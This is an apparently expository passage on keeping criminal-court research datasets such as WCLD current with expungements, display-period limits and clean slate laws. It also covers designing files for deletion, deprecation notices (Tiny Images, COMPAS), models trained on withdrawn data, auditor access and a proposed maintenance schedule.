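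Expungement doesn't remove every copy of a case record. According to Wisconsin Circuit Court Access' *Frequently asked questions*, the state's Crime Information Bureau, the district attorney and the transport department may all keep their own records of the case. Those agencies may need the record for their official work, whereas anyone, including a curious neighbour, can download an open research file. The agencies' copies therefore seem a weak reason to keep an expunged case in a public dataset. WCLD's makers also got their records from the court, so it seems reasonable for them to follow its decision to expunge a case.

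The website doesn't normally show pardons or appeal decisions, so a maintainer who relies on it will miss some changes. If a thief gives the police someone else's name, a judge can later conceal that name online, but the rest of the case stays visible. Because WCLD links cases by name and date of birth, the thief's case may still count as a reoffence by the innocent person.

| Event | Court website afterwards | Change needed in a file like WCLD |
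|---|---|---|
| A judge expunges a conviction | No record | Delete the case and any trace of it in the person's other rows |
| An appeal court overturns a conviction | No change until the circuit court alters its own entry | Delete the conviction and correct any recidivism label based on it |
| The governor pardons someone | No change | Delete the case if the person asks |
| A judge conceals a name because of identity theft | The case without the name | Separate the case from the innocent person's other cases |
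| The display period ends | No case online | Delete the case from the open version |

The display period affects by far the most people. Wisconsin shows misdemeanours and criminal traffic cases online for 20 years after final judgment, most felonies for 50 years and the most serious felonies for 75. Cases stay longer if there is an active warrant or appeal, or if someone still owes money. The most serious charge in about 76% of WCLD's cases is a misdemeanour, counting criminal traffic offences. Roughly 1.1 million cases should therefore leave the website between 2020 and 2038. Most of those from before December 2006 have already reached their limit.

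### WCLD's maintenance terms

The WCLD datasheet sets no date for deleting anything. Ash and colleagues answered the question about limits on keeping people's data with only "Public information under applicable law", which doesn't cover a record that has stopped being public. They wrote that existing entries were unlikely to change, and that if they did, the older version would remain available.

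Keeping old versions of a court-records dataset can defeat the purpose of a deletion, although it is normally good practice because it lets other scientists repeat a study. Anyone could compare the old file with the new one and list the cases that had disappeared. A missing theft from 2018 would suggest an expungement, while a missing misdemeanour from 2003 would mean little because its display period has ended.

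Users can't keep their own copies up to date either, because the makers removed the case numbers needed to check whether a case is still public. The woman with the expunged theft could write to the professor named in the datasheet, but only if she had heard of WCLD and could recognise herself in a row without a name.

Companies that subscribe to the same court records have stricter duties. The Wisconsin Court System's 2022 agreement requires them to update their records within seven days of receiving new information and to destroy or change data when the courts' computing office tells them to. They may not charge anyone for removing a record. When the subscription ends, they must destroy what they downloaded and certify this in writing within 30 business days.

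However, they may keep information already included in a publication or used for a research paper or other analysis. WCLD's makers subscribed before the 2022 form, so their terms may have differed, but under this wording they could probably keep the published dataset. The exception makes sense for ordinary papers, because an average sentence doesn't identify anyone and researchers shouldn't have to recalculate it each time a clerk expunges a case. A downloadable file with a row for every case is more like a background-check company's database, and the same duty to update would suit it better.

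### Designing for deletion

The makers of a new file can plan for deletion by giving each row a random number and keeping a private key that links these numbers to court case numbers. The key doesn't have to include names, but the makers should still encrypt it and store it away from the data, because anyone with a case number can find the defendant on the court website. With the key, the maintainer can update the file as follows.

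1. Look up every case number through the court's data service.
2. If a case is missing, try again a few days later in case the service was faulty. Then delete the row.
3. Find the person's other rows and recalculate any column that used the missing case.
4. Publish a new dated release and take down the old one.

A script could do most of the lookups. At one case a second, 1,476,967 cases would take about 17 days. *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) describes a dataset maker who planned similar scripts to check whether items were still available at their source. It also suggests holding back spare data to replace deleted items. That would help with a balanced collection of photographs, but a file like WCLD already contains nearly every eligible case, so it has no spare cases to use as replacements.

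Step 3 is easy to forget. If the woman also had a conviction from 2017 that remained public, WCLD would mark it as followed by a new offence because of the 2018 theft. Deleting the theft would still leave a column showing that she reoffended. If the theft conviction had been overturned, the maintainer could change that label to "no", provided there was no other new offence, but if it had been expunged, "no" would give researchers false data. Leaving the label blank would be more accurate, but a blank after a short sentence would stand out because WCLD otherwise has blanks only after long ones. The safest choice is to delete all her rows from the open version and keep the 2017 case, with a blank outcome, in the restricted version.

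Deletion also distorts the data. Expunged records belong to young people who completed their sentences, and who probably reoffend less than others their age. As the maintainer removes these records, the young defendants left in the file will look riskier as a group, and so will any young person scored by a model trained on it. The release notes should therefore give the number of deletions by age group and offence, with small counts merged so that nobody can be identified.

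*Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) recommends assigning a new version number whenever a file changes, recording what changed and naming a contact for each dataset. Authors can then cite the version they used. For court records, the old version should move to restricted storage, where people can apply to use it to check published results. If users had to register for the data, the maintainer can also write to them and require them to replace their copies, which isn't possible with WCLD's open licence.

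Keeping the key conflicts with the usual advice to destroy identifying information as soon as possible. A team that destroys the key early protects defendants from a leak but can no longer correct the file. A reasonable compromise is to keep the key while the dataset is available and destroy it when the dataset is withdrawn.

### How other legal collections handle sealed and juvenile records

Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022), in *Pile of Law*, described a 256-gigabyte collection of legal texts for training language models. They mostly kept each document as the court or agency published it, reasoning that governments had already weighed privacy against openness. They checked for leaked social security numbers and tried to keep search engines from indexing the collection.

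A person who wants something removed from Pile of Law first asks the court or other original source to take it down, then tells the researchers, who update their copy. If the source refuses and the material is especially harmful, the researchers consider the request themselves. This spares them from judging every dispute, and they can usually find the text because it contains names. The same process would work less well for WCLD. The woman with the expunged theft has already persuaded a court to act, and it seems unfair to expect her to search for every research copy too. The maintainer's regular check should come first, and personal requests should cover anything it misses.

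A dataset that follows its source also follows the laws of the source's country, and these differ widely. Henderson and colleagues found that US federal courts almost never remove a criminal case from the public record. Canada allows people to have most criminal records cleared after a period of good behaviour. Germany automatically seals nearly all criminal records after a set time, and its courts have fined people for publicising a cleared record. Henderson and colleagues suggest treating the American rules as a minimum, which leaves a dataset's makers free to protect people more.

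The countries agree much more about children. Nearly all the systems in the comparison protect the identities of minors, and outside some US states the public can't see juvenile criminal records. Champaign County, Illinois, whose rules Abrams and Sanfilippo examined, gives no public access to juvenile delinquency cases or to sealed or expunged ones. Wisconsin also generally keeps juvenile criminal cases confidential. But the Wisconsin DOJ dashboard, according to its description, excludes only juveniles "who were treated as juveniles in court", so it may include those tried as adults. The makers of a research file could remove everyone who was under 18 at the time of the offence and lose few cases.

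### Automatic record clearing

Pennsylvania passed the first American "clean slate" law in 2018. Under such laws, the state automatically seals eligible records once people have gone long enough without a new conviction. At least ten other states have followed. New York's law took effect in November 2024 and gives the courts until November 2027 to seal eligible convictions. Its waiting period is three years for misdemeanours and eight for most felonies.

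Automatic sealing laws make it much harder to defend a research file that is never updated. When people have to petition a court to seal their records, the file becomes outdated one case at a time. Under automatic sealing, a 2026 copy of New York's public conviction records could include a very large number that the courts had sealed by the end of 2027. The maintainer can't reliably predict which ones from the conviction date alone, because a new conviction or unfinished supervision can delay sealing, so they still need to check the file against the source.

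Clean slate laws mainly govern how courts and state agencies handle their own records. Whether a law also covers a researcher's earlier copy depends on the law's wording and on any contract under which the researcher got the data. A team should ask a lawyer in the relevant state before release, but it can promise to delete sealed cases even where the law doesn't require it. In Wisconsin, where expungement still depends on a judge, Wisconsin Lawyer's *Forgive and Forget* (2026) argues that the law's wording and application leave significant gaps, so a maintainer may have to deal with rule changes there too.

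### When to withdraw a dataset

Whether a dataset should be corrected or withdrawn depends on the fault. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) describes a range of responses, from an update that keeps the sound parts and repairs the rest to full deprecation, which tells people to stop using the dataset. The COMPAS data would benefit from an update, since ProPublica could remove the names from the file, along with the records of the 998 people who are included only because of the follow-up mistake.

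Withdrawal is the better choice for a file like WCLD if someone shows how to identify large numbers of defendants, if courts start using models trained on it, or if nobody will pay for maintenance. Leaving an unmaintained file online is also a decision, because the file contains more expunged and expired cases every year.

*A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) sets out what a withdrawal notice should cover. The table applies the paper's headings to an invented court dataset.

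| Part of the framework | Example |
|---|---|
| Reason and risk | A researcher has shown that the neighbourhood figures reveal defendants' postal areas. |
| Reducing the effects of removal | We have published a coarser version that most studies can use instead. |
| Appeals | If you have a study under way, you have 30 days to ask for more time. |
| Timeline | Downloads stopped today. Please delete your copy within 90 days. |
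| Access after withdrawal | Auditors, courts and historians may apply to use the old file on a secure server until 2032. |
| Publication checks | Please state in any new paper which version you used. We have asked conferences to check. |

The notice should replace the download link at the same address, so that visitors can find out why the file was removed. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* recommends keeping the notice and the original description at the dataset's permanent identifier. The maintainer should also write to registered users and to websites that host copies. Luccioni and colleagues propose a central repository to record changes and withdrawals, so that researchers would know where to look.

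#### The NeurIPS rule

Under the NeurIPS code of ethics, authors should confirm with a dataset's creators that it is still available for use. They should not use a dataset its original author has taken down, except for an audit or critical assessment. NeurIPS also keeps a list of known deprecated datasets, which helps reviewers who have not heard of a withdrawal.

The rule depends on the original author taking action. ProPublica still hosts the COMPAS data, so a researcher can use them as a benchmark without breaking the rule, even if critics object to the file. *Deprecating Benchmarks* would allow government agencies, industry groups and public-interest organisations to declare a dataset deprecated when its makers have abandoned it or outsiders are better placed to judge. These bodies would have to be open about their motives. A police union and a defendants' group might both want to deprecate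 a file on officers' misconduct, for opposite reasons.

#### Tiny Images

In 2020, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology withdrew Tiny Images, a dataset of nearly 80 million 32-by-32-pixel images, after Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane reported that its categories included racist and misogynistic slurs. The researchers had collected the images automatically from the web, using a long list of nouns as search terms. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024) gives the derogatory categories and offensive images as the reasons for the withdrawal.

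The creators decided against cleaning the dataset because, they said, it was too large and the pictures too small for people to check by eye. They took it offline permanently and asked everyone to stop using it and delete their copies. The withdrawal was clear and honest, and the stated reason made it hard to argue that a quick filter would be enough. But if everyone had complied, nobody could have checked the critics' findings or studied how the labels had affected models. Keeping a restricted copy for auditors would have avoided that.

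The withdrawal of Tiny Images also left it unclear whether researchers should keep using datasets derived from it. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two of the most popular image benchmarks, were selected from Tiny Images and remained in use. That may be reasonable, since people had checked their labels by hand and the categories are ordinary ones such as frogs and lorries. A withdrawal notice should list the known derivatives and identify those with the same fault. For WCLD, the derivatives would include the partly synthetic datasets that three of its creators made from Wisconsin records.

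*An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* found that the licences of Tiny Images and other withdrawn datasets did not address the problems that led to withdrawal. This is another reason to use a signed agreement.

#### Trained models

Deleting a row doesn't remove its influence from models already trained on it, though how much this matters depends on the model. A logistic regression trained on 1.5 million cases stores only a few coefficients, and one theft case hardly affects them. A nearest-neighbour model, which predicts from the most similar past cases, normally stores the cases themselves, so sharing the model means sharing the records. Some newer models for tabular data read the training rows each time they make a prediction, so their users can replace the file without retraining.

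Most models of court data can be retrained in minutes or hours, so the maintainer can reasonably ask users to retrain on the new release when they next update their work. If the maintainer withdraws the whole file because of a serious fault, people should also stop distributing models trained on it. Regulators have occasionally forced companies to delete models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required this of Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had developed face-recognition models with its users' photos. The commission had accused Everalbum of deceiving those users, so the case offers little basis for forcing a researcher who obtained court records lawfully to delete a model. A signed agreement could include that requirement.

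#### Access for auditors

An auditor may need the withdrawn file to find out whether a model's errors came from its training data, and a defendant's lawyer may need it to challenge a score. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025), summarising Luccioni's framework, notes that access after deprecation is usually limited to research, legal or historical purposes. An archive with a secure server could provide this access for a fixed period. The audit copy should leave out expunged cases unless the audit concerns them and the law allows their use. A lawyer would need that exception to show that a tool counted an expunged conviction against a client.

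### A maintenance schedule

Regular checks would require paying for continued access to Wisconsin's court records. At the price in the 2022 agreement, ten years would cost $125,000, compared with the $12,500 that WCLD's makers paid for one year. A team that can't raise this could ask the courts for a list of removed case numbers, since the clerks' systems keep those numbers after an expungement. The courts would have to send the list confidentially, because anyone with an old copy of the website's records could use it to identify the expunged cases. If neither is possible, the team should plan to withdraw the dataset sooner.

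The schedule below is for a dataset like WCLD with gated access. The data steward should be an employee with a deputy, and the team should publish both names with a shared email address.

| Task | When | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Answer people who ask for a correction or deletion | Within 20 working days | Data steward |
| Carry out a court order or an instruction from the court system | Within seven days | Data steward |
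| Check every case number against the court's records | Every six months | Data engineer |
| Publish a corrected release and tell users to delete the old one | After each six-monthly check | Data steward |
| Stop downloads after a serious privacy fault | The same day | Data steward or deputy |
| Check who can open the private key | Every year | University's information security officer |
| Search for new papers, models and tools that use the data | Every year | Lead researcher |
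| Check for changes in record-clearing laws | Every year | University lawyer |
| Decide whether to continue, restrict or withdraw the dataset | Every two years | Lead researcher, with an outside reviewer who can require a pause |
| Withdraw the file and destroy the key | After ten years, unless the team renews its funding | Data steward |

If the steward leaves, the deputy takes over until the lead researcher appoints a new steward. If both posts are empty, the host archive stops downloads until someone fills one of them.
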